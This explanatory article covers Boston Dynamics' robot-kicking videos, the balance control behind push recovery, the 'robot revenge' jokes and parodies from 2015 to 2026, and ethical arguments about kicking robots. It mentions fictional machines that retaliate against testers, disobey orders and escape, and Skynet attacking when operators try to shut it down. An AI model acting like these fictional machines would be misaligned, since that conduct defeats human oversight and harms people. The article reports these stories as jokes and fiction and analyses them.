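# Boston Dynamics robot-kicking memes and jokes about machine revenge

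## Why Boston Dynamics pushed and kicked its robots on camera

Boston Dynamics, based in Waltham, Massachusetts, is an American company that builds legged robots. Its short YouTube videos made it famous well before it had much to sell. Many of them show a push test, in which an engineer kicks a robot, shoves it or gets in its way to see whether it keeps its balance or finishes its job. Since 2015, viewers have joked that the machines will remember who hurt them and one day retaliate. The joke covers several different reactions. A viewer can feel sorry for a kicked robot without believing that it has a mind, and can believe that it has some sort of mind without expecting revenge.

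Marc Raibert, who had run legged-robot laboratories at Carnegie Mellon and MIT, founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. The four-legged robot that made the company's name, BigDog, had a gasoline engine and walked forest trails at a Marine Corps base with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert* (2024). Spot, a quieter electric quadruped weighing about 160 pounds, followed in February 2015. SpotMini, the ancestor of the robot now sold as Spot, weighs 25 kg, or 30 kg with its arm, according to Vision Systems Design's *Vision-guided quadruped robot from Boston Dynamics now opens doors* (2018). Google owned the company when the Spot and first hockey-stick videos came out, and SoftBank bought it in 2017. Pearl's *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (2026) reports that Hyundai now owns the company, that former Amazon scientist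 Rohit Prasad became its chief executive in October 2026, and that it plans to put 25,000 of its Atlas humanoids to work in Hyundai and Kia factories.

### The push tests

Boston Dynamics engineers were kicking robots on camera before Spot. When the Spot video appeared, Vice's *People Can't Stop Kicking Robots* grouped it with older clips of engineers kicking two versions of BigDog and called the kick the company's "signature move". Vice asked the company why it did this and got no reply, so it guessed that a kick might be an easy stress test, a way of showing off, or both.

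The Spot video runs for two minutes. The robot climbs stairs, walks up hills and takes a kick in a corridor of the company's building, then regains its balance and continues. The video drew almost 3 million views in two days, according to the magazine Discover. The company published only a four-sentence description with it and gave no hint of what the robot was for.

Keay (2016), in *Google Puts Boston Dynamics Up for Sale in Robotics Retreat*, reproduced Bloomberg's description of the Atlas video of 23 February 2016: one humanoid trudges through snow, another lifts a box onto a shelf and stays upright while a man tries to push it over with a hockey stick, and a third falls over and gets back up.

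Two years later, the hockey stick appeared again in a video of SpotMini opening a door. *Boston Dynamics' SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door* (Crowe, 2018) describes the robot reaching for the handle with its arm while a man tries to stop it. Entrepreneur reported that he hits the robot with the stick, slams the door it has just opened and then pulls the robot backwards on a lead fixed to its rear. The robot eventually gets through. An operator had placed it in front of the door and given it a "Go" command, after which it worked without human help.

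This last test is more demanding than the earlier ones. A kick in the side tests the robot's balance, but when an engineer shuts the door again, the software has to detect that a step of the task has been undone and go back to it.

### How a shoved robot stays upright

A table stands because its legs enclose a wide area and its weight stays inside that area. Early walking machines balanced the same way. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Raibert recalled a conference talk about a six-legged robot that always kept at least three feet on the ground and moved very slowly. He thought this was wrong, since people and animals "bounce and fly", and decided to try the opposite. His first machines hopped on a single leg like a pogo stick. They could not stand still, and stayed up only by putting the foot down in the right place on each landing. Staying upright by continually moving and placing the feet is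 called dynamic balance.

A viewer watching a robot walk across a flat floor can't tell whether it is replaying a fixed sequence of steps. A shove at an arbitrary moment is a good test because it requires a step that nobody scripted.

A shove of 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15 kg suitcase, adds half a metre per second to a 30 kg robot's speed in the direction of the push if it lasts a tenth of a second. The controller, the software that drives the joints, estimates the new speed from the robot's sensors. It then calculates where a foot must land for the body to coast to a stop above it, a place engineers call the capture point.

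The simplest way to find it treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, a weight on top of a light, stiff leg. While the weight moves towards the new foothold, gravity slows it down; once past the foothold, gravity speeds it up and the robot topples. If the foot lands too close, the body sails over it and keeps falling in the direction of the shove. If the foot lands too far out, the body stops short and falls back. In between lies one distance at which the body arrives above the foot with no speed left:

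distance = speed × √(height ÷ gravity)

The height is that of the centre of mass, roughly hip height. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the rule, with the distance measured from the point below the body's current position. For a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s and a height of 0.6 m, the square root is about 0.25 seconds, so the foot must land about 12 cm to the side, or twice as far if the speed doubles.

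Twelve centimetres is the best case, because it assumes that the foot gets there instantly. A real leg takes time to swing while the body keeps falling, so a kicked robot has to step quickly as well as in the right place. *Torque-Controlled Stepping-Strategy Push Recovery* (2017), a study on the research humanoid iCub, includes this delay in the formula. With the numbers above and a step that lasts 0.2 seconds, the target moves to about 28 cm from the old foothold.

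A robot can recover from a push without stepping if the capture point stays inside the area that its feet enclose. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) explains that the robot can do this by pressing harder with one side of the foot or by swinging its upper body. If the point lies outside that area, the robot must step, and if the point lies beyond the reach of its leg, one step will not be enough. A trotting quadruped moves its legs in diagonal pairs, so the two feet on the ground enclose almost no area, and even a modest sideways shove forces it to step.

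The pendulum is a textbook model, not Boston Dynamics' code. Real legs have weight, bodies twist, and Spot has four feet to choose from. Raibert has described Spot's control system as many separate controllers, each responsible for a small range of situations, but every one of them has to solve the problem that the pendulum model describes.

### What the controller keeps of a shove

The rule uses a speed, a height and the strength of gravity, but not the cause of the speed. The robot therefore needs to take the same step after a kick, a gust of wind or a slip on ice if each leaves its body moving in the same way.

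The calculation also doesn't need a record of the push after it ends. In *Torque-Controlled Stepping-Strategy Push Recovery*, the software repeatedly recomputes the foothold from the robot's current state, so a past push affects the result only through any motion that remains and has no effect once the robot is at rest. Raibert described Spot similarly on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that the controller plans for the next second or second and a half, then recalculates a tenth of a second later.

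Some information does remain after a shove. Raibert explained that the software tracks the robot's progress in opening a door, so it can return to the handle after an interruption. The robots also keep logs, which Boston Dynamics, in a web article about filming Atlas, says its engineers study after each run before adjusting the code. A record of a bad fall may well exist, but people read it to make the next fall less likely. An engineer could add a camera system that stored attackers' faces, but the robot doesn't need one to balance.

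Engineers no longer write all of the balancing rules for newer controllers by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries movements in simulation, receives a score for good ones, and gradually adjusts a neural network to score higher. Boston Dynamics adopted the method slowly. Raibert said in 2018 that the company did only "a little bit of learning here and there". By November 2026, an Atlas experiment combined classical control with whole-body reinforcement learning, according to Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026).

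Research groups elsewhere publish their training recipes, and simulated shoves are a regular ingredient:

| Humanoid controller (2026) | Simulated push during training |
|---|---|
| *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* | up to 0.5 m/s of added speed along each horizontal axis, at intervals |
| *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* | up to 2 m/s, every 10 seconds |
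| *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* | 50–300 newtons on the torso for 0.1–0.2 seconds |
| *ReLoco* | up to 5 m/s forwards or backwards and 3 m/s sideways, every 15–20 seconds |

The mildest of these matches the worked example above. The most violent is deliberately strong enough to knock the simulated robot down, so that it also learns to get up. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* describes 4,096 simulated robots training side by side. If each is pushed once every ten seconds, that makes about 400 pushes per second of simulated time.

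Simulated pushes leave such a network with a general skill at recovering. Each push is a random number that the program adds to the robot's velocity, and it includes no information about an attacker. In the same study, the researchers copied the finished network to the real robot and did not train it further, so a real kick would move the robot without changing the network.

### Raibert's reasons

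Raibert gave his fullest defence of the pushing in a 2018 talk to an MIT class, transcribed under the title *Marc Raibert*. The last question came from a six-and-a-half-year-old, who asked why the people push the robots. Raibert's answer confirmed Vice's second guess. He said that the robots are always balancing themselves and that the company wanted to show that they stay on their feet when somebody knocks them. "So we're kind of showing off," he added.

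In one talk, Raibert showed several clips of engineers disturbing robots and called the idea behind them probably the most important thing he wanted to show that evening. He argued that if the low-level software handles disturbances, the software that plans a task does not have to account for every detail of the real world. A robot that can open a door only when nothing goes wrong is of little use in a building full of people.

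The company also tolerates an unusual amount of damage to its robots, which makes a kick in a corridor seem fairly mild. It sums up this approach as "build it, break it, fix it". Raibert told the MIT class that colleagues elsewhere admired their robots too much to risk them, while his own were "designed to get bashed to bits" and staff were on hand to repair them daily. The first push test of one robot led to $5,000 of repairs to a new employee's vintage BMW. Atlas later needed 109 attempts over about six weeks to master climbing three big steps.

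Raibert also had a showman's reason for including the pushes in the videos, which he gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He had learned that people weren't impressed by film of his first hopping machine that moved freely in three dimensions if all it did was hop: "it's a so what". Once they had seen how easily and quickly it fell over, they appreciated what it was doing when it stayed up. He also believed that a video should need no explanation, and until around 2020 he had the final edit of most of the company's videos. A shove suits that approach because it shows the difficulty and the solution in about two seconds, without a caption.

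He told the MIT class that people had branded the company "robot abusers" when it was only trying to show how good the robots were at balancing. He compared this to a video of himself pushing his one-year-old daughter to test her balance. He had knocked her over, though he said that "wasn't my goal". The comparison addresses motive, since a push can be a test and carry no hostility. It doesn't settle whether the pushing was wise or right, which ethicists have argued about separately.

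The founder had a reputation to defend, and he gave these recollections after the criticism had started. Still, they are not especially flattering. He admitted to showing off, said it was "fun being bad boys", and in 2024 called the hockey stick "the fun part". Other laboratories also push their humanoids in simulation for the same engineering purpose, with no audience to impress, which supports his explanation.

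### How the company changed its videos

Boston Dynamics seems to have expected some sympathy for Spot from the start, since the 2015 video included a joking line that no robots were harmed in its making. By 2018 the company was making the point seriously. It wrote "This testing does not irritate or harm the robot" under the film of SpotMini at the door, according to Futurism's *Boston Dynamics's SpotMini Is Really, Really Determined to Open Doors*. "Harm" could refer to damage, but "irritate" makes sense only as a reply to viewers who thought the robot might mind.

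Google was also worried, though more about the robots than the shoves. On 17 March 2016 Bloomberg reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had put Boston Dynamics up for sale, and quoted internal e-mails about the previous month's Atlas video. According to Discover's *Google Steps Away from Humanoid Robot PR Problem*, Courtney Hohne, a director of communications, had written of "negative threads about it being terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs" and suggested that colleagues distance Google's research laboratory X from the video. The reports do not show that the video led to the sale. Fortune (2016) reported that executives could not see how to make money from humanoids and expected no marketable product for several years, and Discover also gave this as the weightier reason for the sale.

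In the 2018 talk, Raibert said the company had "adjusted a little bit" and no longer usually pushed robots in its videos. It had used banana peels instead, so that a robot could crash without the engineers' "fingerprints on it". He had also been watching the ratio of likes to dislikes on YouTube, which had become much higher, and he credited this partly to "not looking like we're abusing the robots". This is weak evidence about what viewers minded, because the robots and their tricks had changed over the same years. In the same talk, however, Raibert previewed the company's unreleased video of the door test, which included a hockey stick.

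Boston Dynamics used the hockey stick again in August 2025, in a joint video with the Toyota Research Institute. *Man With Hockey Stick Can't Stop Boston Dynamics' Atlas* describes how an employee just out of frame used it to make Atlas's job harder while the robot sorted robot parts from a crate into a bin. He slid the crate away and shut one of its lids; Atlas pulled the crate back, opened the lid and continued. Toyota (2025) called this "interference". It is still a push test, but in these moments he used the stick on the crate rather than on the robot's body.

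A more recent video, from 9 November 2026, shows Atlas on wheels. It dashes sideways, balances on one wheel and makes a 360-degree spinning jump. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) does not mention a shove. The stunt now provides the difficulty that an engineer's kick did in 2015.

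## How the jokes about robot revenge developed, 2015 to 2026

Viewers' jokes about the push tests take three forms. Some viewers pity the robot and scold the engineer. Others predict that the machines will one day rise up, sometimes because of how people treated them. A third group bargains, asking the future rulers to remember them as friends. The pity jokes work as long as the robot looks hurt, but the predictions require a robot that could strike back. For the bargaining jokes to make sense, the robot must also keep track of individual people, since otherwise it couldn't spare its friends.

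### Spot in 2015

People who pitied Spot sometimes acknowledged that it was only a machine. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* reported that Reddit users called the February 2015 video "rude". One user knew the robot was "not sentient" but still expected to feel "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it. CNNMoney found the video hard to watch because Spot looked so much like a dog.

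The animal-rights group PETA (People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals) said that it dealt with real animal abuse every day and "won't lose sleep over this incident". It considered kicking a four-legged robot far better than kicking a dog, and it did not claim that Spot could suffer. But it said that most reasonable people found even the idea of such violence inappropriate, and cited the viewers' comments as evidence.

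Some of the press joked about the outrage. The Register's *NERDS KICK PUPPY 'bot in brutal attack* described the "not-so-serious outrage" over the video, remarked on how hurt Spot looked, and predicted that the engineers would be less relaxed about kicking robots that had lasers.

Readers were already joking about retaliation in the comments under Boing Boing's *People love kicking robotic dogs*. "Man, I am going to be an easy target when they take over," one wrote. Another imagined that "the next revision will fight back". In a longer joke, a commenter advised people to get the thrill of kicking robot dogs out of their systems now, because within a few years the robots would work for the police, and a later law would license them to kill anyone who bothered them.

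This thread is useful because no journalist selected the best comments. About five of the roughly twenty comments mention robots chasing, hurting or ruling people. One reader describes being more distressed by watching Spot scramble to recover than by watching BigDog, and wonders whether Spot is just cuter. Another is bored with the kicking ("We get it, it balances"). The rest discuss foot-sweeping cats, walking on ice and how much better the robots have become at stairs.

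### Atlas and the hockey stick, 2016

All three forms of the joke appeared within a day of the Atlas video of 23 February 2016. Darrow (2016) collected tweets about the video for Fortune the next afternoon in *Robot Lovers Say ‘Stop the Abuse!’*. "Am i the only one feeling sad watching a robot being abused?" asked one viewer. Another connected the hockey stick with Pink Shirt Day, an anti-bullying campaign that fell that week. An account run by the news site Daily Dot introduced Atlas as a "soon-to-be killer robot". One user made the bargaining joke: "Hello, new robot overlord…Remember, we're friends?"

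By then the joke was familiar enough to annoy people. One user responded to the news with "Blah blah blah Next Gen Robot Overlord". Darrow called the overlord meme inevitable, then ended with a version of it by asking why anyone would tempt fate.

Other viewers made parodies. Digital Trends' *The latest Boston Dynamics video has inspired tons of ‘Robot Lives Matter’* describes one by a YouTube user, Michael Leip, who dubbed the footage with Alex, the male text-to-speech voice on Apple computers, so that Atlas narrates its first day. Other people then made their own versions, some with explicit language.

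Greg Killian edited clips of engineers kicking, pushing and tricking robots into a mock charity appeal called "Robot Lives Matter", a play on the name of the Black Lives Matter movement. The video imitated commercials by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA), but changed "Animals" to "Androids". It had 680,000 views when Digital Trends wrote about it, and Killian was selling T-shirts and promising 10 percent of the proceeds to the real ASPCA. Digital Trends called this kind of response "sarcastic sympathy". Viewers could share the video because they pitied the robots or because a charity for robots seemed absurd.

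According to Digital Trends, the running joke that week was that Boston Dynamics had brought the world a step closer to Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The comparison fits an uprising better than revenge, because Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, not in response to physical abuse.

People also predicted violence from robots in videos that were famous for reasons other than kicking, such as the robot's size and agility. In February 2017, Boston Dynamics introduced Handle, a 6.5-foot-tall robot that balances on two wheels and can jump four feet high. Twitter gathered the reactions under a headline saying that Handle could "jump, lift, skate and probably kill you", according to Know Your Meme's *Boston Dynamics*.

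### SpotMini at the door, 2018

Two videos released just over a week apart in February 2018 allow a rough comparison. In the earlier one, a SpotMini opens a door and holds it for a second robot. In *Boston Dynamics’ Latest Scary Robot Opens Doors for Its Friends*, Meyer (2018) told readers who were counting on doors to protect them from robot overlords that they were out of luck. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *People freaked out after robot dogs opened a door* (2018) recalled the scene in *Jurassic Park* in which velociraptors open a kitchen door. In both jokes, the danger is that the robot can now get in, and neither joke gives it a reason to be angry.

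A 2018 video of a man using a hockey stick to obstruct a Boston Dynamics robot prompted jokes about revenge. Entrepreneur took it as a hint not to "try the patience of our future robot overlords too much", and reminded readers that Spot had been kicked three years earlier. BroBible announced that the robots were "beginning to fight back" and that humanity must put aside its differences and stop them. Live Science used the same idea in its headline, *The Day Humans Taught Robots to Fight Back*.

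SpotMini did not fight anyone in the film. BroBible also printed the company's explanation of the test, so its writer knew the test's purpose when making the joke.

The Inquirer's article opened by welcoming "our new robot dog overlords". This adapts a line from a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, in which a newsreader believes giant ants are about to conquer the Earth and quickly offers to help them. Bargaining with a conqueror was therefore a stock joke long before anyone kicked Spot, and journalists used it as readily as their readers did.

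Boston Dynamics' silence probably encouraged the jokes, because writers who had a striking video and no one to interview about it could add little except a reaction. In October 2018, Axios' *Boston Dynamics’ inscrutable robots* collected complaints from people who covered or followed the field. They said the company had published videos for years without giving interviews or answering technical questions. James Vincent, a reporter at the Verge, had approached the company several times "and got nothing".

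Raibert doubted that the reactions showed real fear. At a robotics conference in Boston in May 2018, he said that many people on YouTube liked the robots despite headlines calling them scary. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that he wondered whether viewers were afraid only in the way people are at a horror film, "when you're afraid on purpose". He had a reason to want this to be true, but the comments can't disprove it.

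The comments come from the small group of viewers who chose to write. The 2016 Atlas video drew more than 20 million views and 28,400 comments in about a year, according to Know Your Meme, or about one comment for every 700 views. Journalists then selected from such comments, usually for comic effect. A collection like Darrow's shows that a joke was circulating on a given date and what form it took, but not how common it was among viewers or whether the person who wrote "Remember, we're friends?" expected a robot ever to read it.

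### The "Bosstown Dynamics" parody, June 2019

Until 2019, the jokes usually set the robots' revenge in the future. Corridor Digital, a visual-effects studio in Los Angeles, showed it happening in a video that spread over the weekend of 15 June 2019. One of the video's creators had seen the clips of a "random dude" kicking a mechanical dog that then catches its balance, and had long wanted to make something similar with humanoids, according to The Next Web's *Hilarious robot revenge video parodies Boston Dynamics* (2019).

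The video imitates a company demonstration, including a "Bosstown Dynamics" watermark in the corner. A humanoid resembling Atlas passes boxes and balances on blocks while two men test it. One kicks it, hits it with a hockey stick and uses the stick to push a box out of its reach, much as the real engineer had done in 2016. Digital Trends' *Tormented robot pulls a gun on its creators* attributes the comedy to the increasingly absurd abuse. The men trip the robot and hit it while it is down. They throw boxes at its head and beat it with a folding chair, then one shoots at it as it tries to pick up a package.

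The robot turns on the two men during a game of keep-away, at 2:33 according to BGR's *This Fake Video Perfectly Imagines What Will Happen When The Robots Decide*. It kicks one man in the groin, drop-kicks the other, spins round, grabs the package and flings it at the camera. At the end it marches both men away at gunpoint. Business Insider noted that they had used the same gun on the robot.

The studio's robot was computer-generated. A performer wore a motion-capture suit, which recorded his movements so that animators could apply them to the robot. The other two men hit and were hit by this performer, and software then replaced him with the machine. Xsens, which makes the suit, says in *Going viral* that the studio also used a green screen.

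This method helps explain why the parody worked so well. A real Atlas steps after a shove to keep its balance, but the parody's robot moves like an actor playing someone tired, hurt and finally furious, so viewers who saw feelings in it were responding to a human performance. Business Insider found the robot's mechanical noises endearing and its movement "eerily human", and BGR compared it to a child learning to walk.

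The script also combines two forms of the joke. Most of the time before the robot fights back is spent building pity for it, which makes its violence feel deserved. Dorn called the result "amusing but satisfying" in *A Boston Dynamics Atlas Robot Learns to Fight Back*. BGR's writer felt sorry for the robot and ended with a bargaining joke, hoping that more people would treat robots kindly so as not to hasten the day when the machines had had enough.

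By 17 June the video had 4.5 million views, according to Business Insider. Digital Trends reported that many people on social media thought the robot was real. Xsens put the number fooled in the millions, but it sells the suit, and it gave no way to tell who was fooled and who was just entertained. Corridor called the video a tribute to Boston Dynamics, which did not reply to the studio's tweet or to Business Insider's question about what it thought.

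Corridor released a sequel later that year, with a robot soldier. The men abuse it as before, then hand it a shotgun and order it to shoot a target hidden under a box. The target turns out to be a robot dog much like SpotMini. According to Man of Many, the robot refuses, fires the gun to scare the men off and escapes with the dog. This time, the only weapon it fires at a human is a toy dart gun. The film director Neill Blomkamp and the governor of Texas were among those who tweeted the sequel or tweeted at the studio about it, according to Xsens' *Corridor Digital #2*, which also reports that several of the well-known people involved believed the video was real.

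In September 2023 a volunteer fact-checker on Twitter pointed out that somebody had reposted the 2019 parody with its "Bosstown Dynamics" watermark blurred (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). Researchers have also used the footage in an experiment on how people respond to mistreated robots.

### The fake fighting robot of 2023

Another computer-generated clip, in which a white humanoid resembling Atlas does a backflip and throws punches at the air, had already spread that spring. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, traced it to a TikTok post of 29 April 2023 by @Botsom_Dynamics. The British fact-checkers Full Fact counted more than 4.4 million views on TikTok and 3.8 million on Twitter, where it was captioned "Why is Boston Dynamics teaching their robots how to fight?"

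Both organisations judged that the clip was fake. Boston Dynamics had no TikTok account and had not published the clip anywhere else. Real Atlas robots had a blue logo on the front, which the figure in the video lacked, and Snopes found the fake robot much simpler in design. The backflip was the most believable part, because real Atlas robots could do one.

Nobody hits the robot in this clip, and the captions that the fact-checkers quoted don't mention any past kicking. One Twitter user wrote, "I DO NOT LIKE WHERE THIS IS GOING." Another complained that politicians were busy regulating cryptocurrency while robots learned the skills to take over the planet. Like the jokes about Handle, these are predictions that don't involve revenge for mistreatment. Some may not have been jokes, since people who took the fake for a real product had some reason to ask why the company was making it.

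### Other makers' robots, 2025 and 2026

The joke later moved to the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. Real G1s have kicked people, from mechanical or human causes. In December 2025, an engineer in a motion-capture suit tried a martial-arts kick while a G1 was copying his movements. The two were facing the same way, so the robot's matching kick hit him in the groin. The robot then copied him doubling up, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*. The scene closely resembles the climax of Corridor's parody, except that the engineer controlled the kick himself.

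In February 2026, a Unitree G1 robot that had fallen over kicked a man in the nose, causing a heavy nosebleed. According to Futurism, Eren Chen, who shared the footage and claims to work for another robot maker, said this happened because the robot had been trained to do whatever it took to stand up again.

A boy was hurt on 1 June when a G1 robot kicked him in the abdomen at a botanical garden's amusement park in Urumqi, in western China, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI systems. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* says that the robot was running a scripted routine and the boy had wandered too close. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers described the robot as working "as intended". The boy had done nothing to provoke revenge, but Gadget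 Review found people on social media saying that the world was "one software update away from Terminator".

Three months later, a video appeared in which a robot was provoked, unlike in the Urumqi incident. The security-camera footage comes from Volga Store, an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov, where a G1 called Syoma served as a "technical consultant". A man offers Syoma his hand, gets no response and pushes it on the shoulder. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Fights Back After Getting Shoved*, the robot recoils slightly, starts playing cheesy fighting music, drops into a wide stance and throws high kicks while two shop workers try to hold it. One kick appears to hit a worker in the groin. About twenty seconds later, the robot raises its arms and stops.

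Tangermann noted that nobody outside the shop could tell from the film whether someone was controlling the robot remotely, it was following a preset routine, or the people in the shop had staged the scene. In *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store*, a Tom's Guide reporter found what they believed to be the original on the shop's Instagram account, among other comic advertisements that gave the robot a personality. Just before the kicks, an employee appears to touch the robot's back and may have pressed a button. A woman behind the counter hardly reacts. The reporter concluded that the footage was probably not AI-generated but that the incident was likely faked, though they admitted that the woman's calm was the only real evidence. Jin (2026) also mentioned her in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, a Russian news report of 3 September, and said that there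 had been no official comment.

The stance and kicks were probably part of a stored performance, because a controller trying to keep a robot upright doesn't need music. A worker, a remote operator or the shove itself could have started the performance. Even if the shove did, the kicks followed within seconds. A robot can react that quickly without remembering anything, whereas the revenge joke depends on a machine that remembers and retaliates later.

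The clip drew more than nine million views on Instagram, according to *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed* (Guevara, 2026), whose headline suggested that Syoma had got out of bed on the wrong side. Tangermann quoted one person, apparently weeping with laughter, who wrote, "They gave that thing a kung-fu beat down mode." Another, who sounded more serious, expected robots to be "ripping peoples arms off in public" before long. The Free Press Journal reported comparisons with *The Terminator*. Open's *Push a robot, get a kick?* came closest to the original joke about Spot, describing how people online wondered whether robots had "finally learned to hold a grudge".

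The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. One of its summaries, *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, takes the kicks seriously, as a genuine attack and a sign of the risks of autonomous systems. The monitor carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views. The entry is dated 3 September, and three days later Tangermann was still asking whether the shop had scripted the fight to get views.

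## Arguments about whether kicking a robot is wrong or risky

Some viewers who disliked the Spot kick said they knew the robot was only a machine. Philosophers and roboticists have since argued over whether disliking the kick makes sense. Most who defend the reaction are concerned about people, such as the kicker or the kicker's next victim, rather than the robot. In the revenge joke, the reason not to kick a robot is instead that doing so might be dangerous for the kicker.

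### Whether a wrong needs a victim

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told CNN in 2015 of kicking a robot, "The only way it's unethical is if the robot could feel pain," as quoted in Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?*. As a roboticist, he was impressed because robots usually fall over when kicked like that.

Sharkey argues that kicking a thing is wrong only if it hurts the thing, and that Spot cannot feel pain. Spot's sensors do measure a shove, but a bathroom scale also measures force without feeling pain. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh concedes in *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) that the two best-known families of moral theory support Sharkey. Traditional moral rules protect humans, so none of them forbids kicking a machine. Under theories that judge acts by their consequences, there is no suffering to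 count against the kick. Coeckelbergh also cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that robots are property and that people owe them nothing, though she leaves open whether future robots might be different.

Other obvious objections to the kick are also weak. In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses a young woman who kicked a robot dog in the head on a night out in Brisbane. Damaging somebody else's robot is wrong for the same reason as damaging their bicycle, but that doesn't explain unease about a company kicking its own robot. Sparrow also gives little weight to onlookers' distress, since almost anything a person does will upset somebody.

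The word "only" is the weak point in Sharkey's claim. He went on to warn that someone who treats a lifelike thing cruelly is more likely to treat a living thing the same way. If he is right, a kick could be wrong because of what it leads to, even though the robot feels nothing.

### Whether cruelty spreads

Sharkey's warning has a long history. Immanuel Kant, the 18th-century German philosopher, believed that people have no direct duties to animals because animals cannot reason. His example was a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn him a living. Kant thought the man does the dog no wrong but damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he needs to treat other people well.

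In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, described parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet. They want to protect an expensive toy, but also to keep the child from learning behavior that would hurt a cat or another child. She suggested that adults, too, may not fully distinguish lifelike things from living ones, and that society might one day protect some robots with laws similar to those against animal abuse.

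Darling later used the same idea to answer the revenge joke. According to MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*, she told an Aspen Ideas Festival audience that people needed to work out "what happens to us if we kick the robots", and that the problem was not robots learning to kick people.

Whether kicking a robot could make people more likely to mistreat living things depends on evidence for three claims. The robot must resemble a living thing closely enough that people respond to both in the same way, treating it roughly must change them, and that change must affect how they treat creatures that can suffer. Researchers have spent decades testing a similar claim about violent video games, in which players also attack things that only look alive.

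Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, combined 28 samples from studies that followed a total of about 21,000 young people over time. The correlation between aggressive games and aggressive behaviour was 0.059, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that number shows that about a third of one percent of the differences in aggression goes along with differences in gaming.

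*Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* lists several analyses that did find a link, including one that concluded that violent games cause aggression and reduce empathy, but it calls the typical effect "not large". Since even the researchers who believe that violent games affect real-life behavior have found only a modest effect, their work is weak evidence that kicking a robot in a corridor puts anyone in danger.

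Games are also an imperfect guide to robots. Selinger (2021), in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, suggested to Darling that a robot, unlike a game character, has a body and shares a room with the person who hits it. Darling answered that nobody had the evidence yet. She had also become more sceptical of the argument's history. She said campaigners in the 1800s told the public, without "a shred of evidence", that cruelty to animals led to cruelty to people, and that the claim caught on partly because of prejudice against the working class.

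Modern evidence about animals is better but hard to interpret. In many US states, officials treat animal abuse as a warning sign of child abuse. Darling (2021), in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, points out that this may show only that violent people are violent towards everyone, not that hurting animals made them violent. Hitting a robot might even be a harmless outlet.

The spillover argument still has some support. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), which calls the danger a "risk of depravity", cites a review that found that people's behaviour towards AI influences how they treat other humans. Sparrow (2020) points out in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* that roboticists who build robots to educate people cannot easily dismiss the idea, because they already assume that what people learn from a machine will affect how they behave elsewhere.

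If cruelty does spread, the people who watched the kicks matter more than the few engineers who did the kicking. Sparrow estimated that the Spot video had about 20 million views. A writer for Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, described exhibiting a home-made copy of BB-8, the ball-shaped robot from *Star Wars*. A little girl walked up, put her foot on it and pushed. The writer strongly suspected that she had learned this from Boston Dynamics' videos, and worried that she might go on to kick pets or classmates. A reader replied that children mistreat robots when no adult is nearby, so she might never have seen the videos.

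### Whether the kick itself can show a vice

Sparrow wanted an argument that would hold even if cruelty to robots never led to cruelty to people or animals. He found one in virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges an act partly by what sort of person would do it.

In one of Sparrow's examples, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He speaks politely to the white robot, but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Neither robot feels anything, and the man may never mistreat a human being. Sparrow expects many people to still call the man's behaviour racist and wrong. He argues that vices consist partly of feelings and fantasies, so a person who enjoys "torturing" a robot is already being cruel, regardless of the consequences.

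Sparrow does not think kindness to a robot is a virtue. In his view, someone who pats a robot dog every day and gives it treats has done nothing admirable. He compares this with how people judge failed attempts, condemning a bungled murder almost as much as a successful one but giving a hopeless attempt to help much less credit than actual help. He also argues that virtue requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works, and so knowing that a robot can't benefit from a treat. Sparrow makes an exception for a viewer who winces at the Spot video out of concern for real dogs, because that reaction can be evidence of a kind character.

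Coeckelbergh (2021) rejected this asymmetry in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* According to *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), he argued that vice also takes practical wisdom, because a person who sets out to harm a robot must know where it is vulnerable. If he is right, Sparrow can't use a person's knowledge of the facts to deny that kindness to robots is virtuous, then ignore that knowledge when he judges cruelty.

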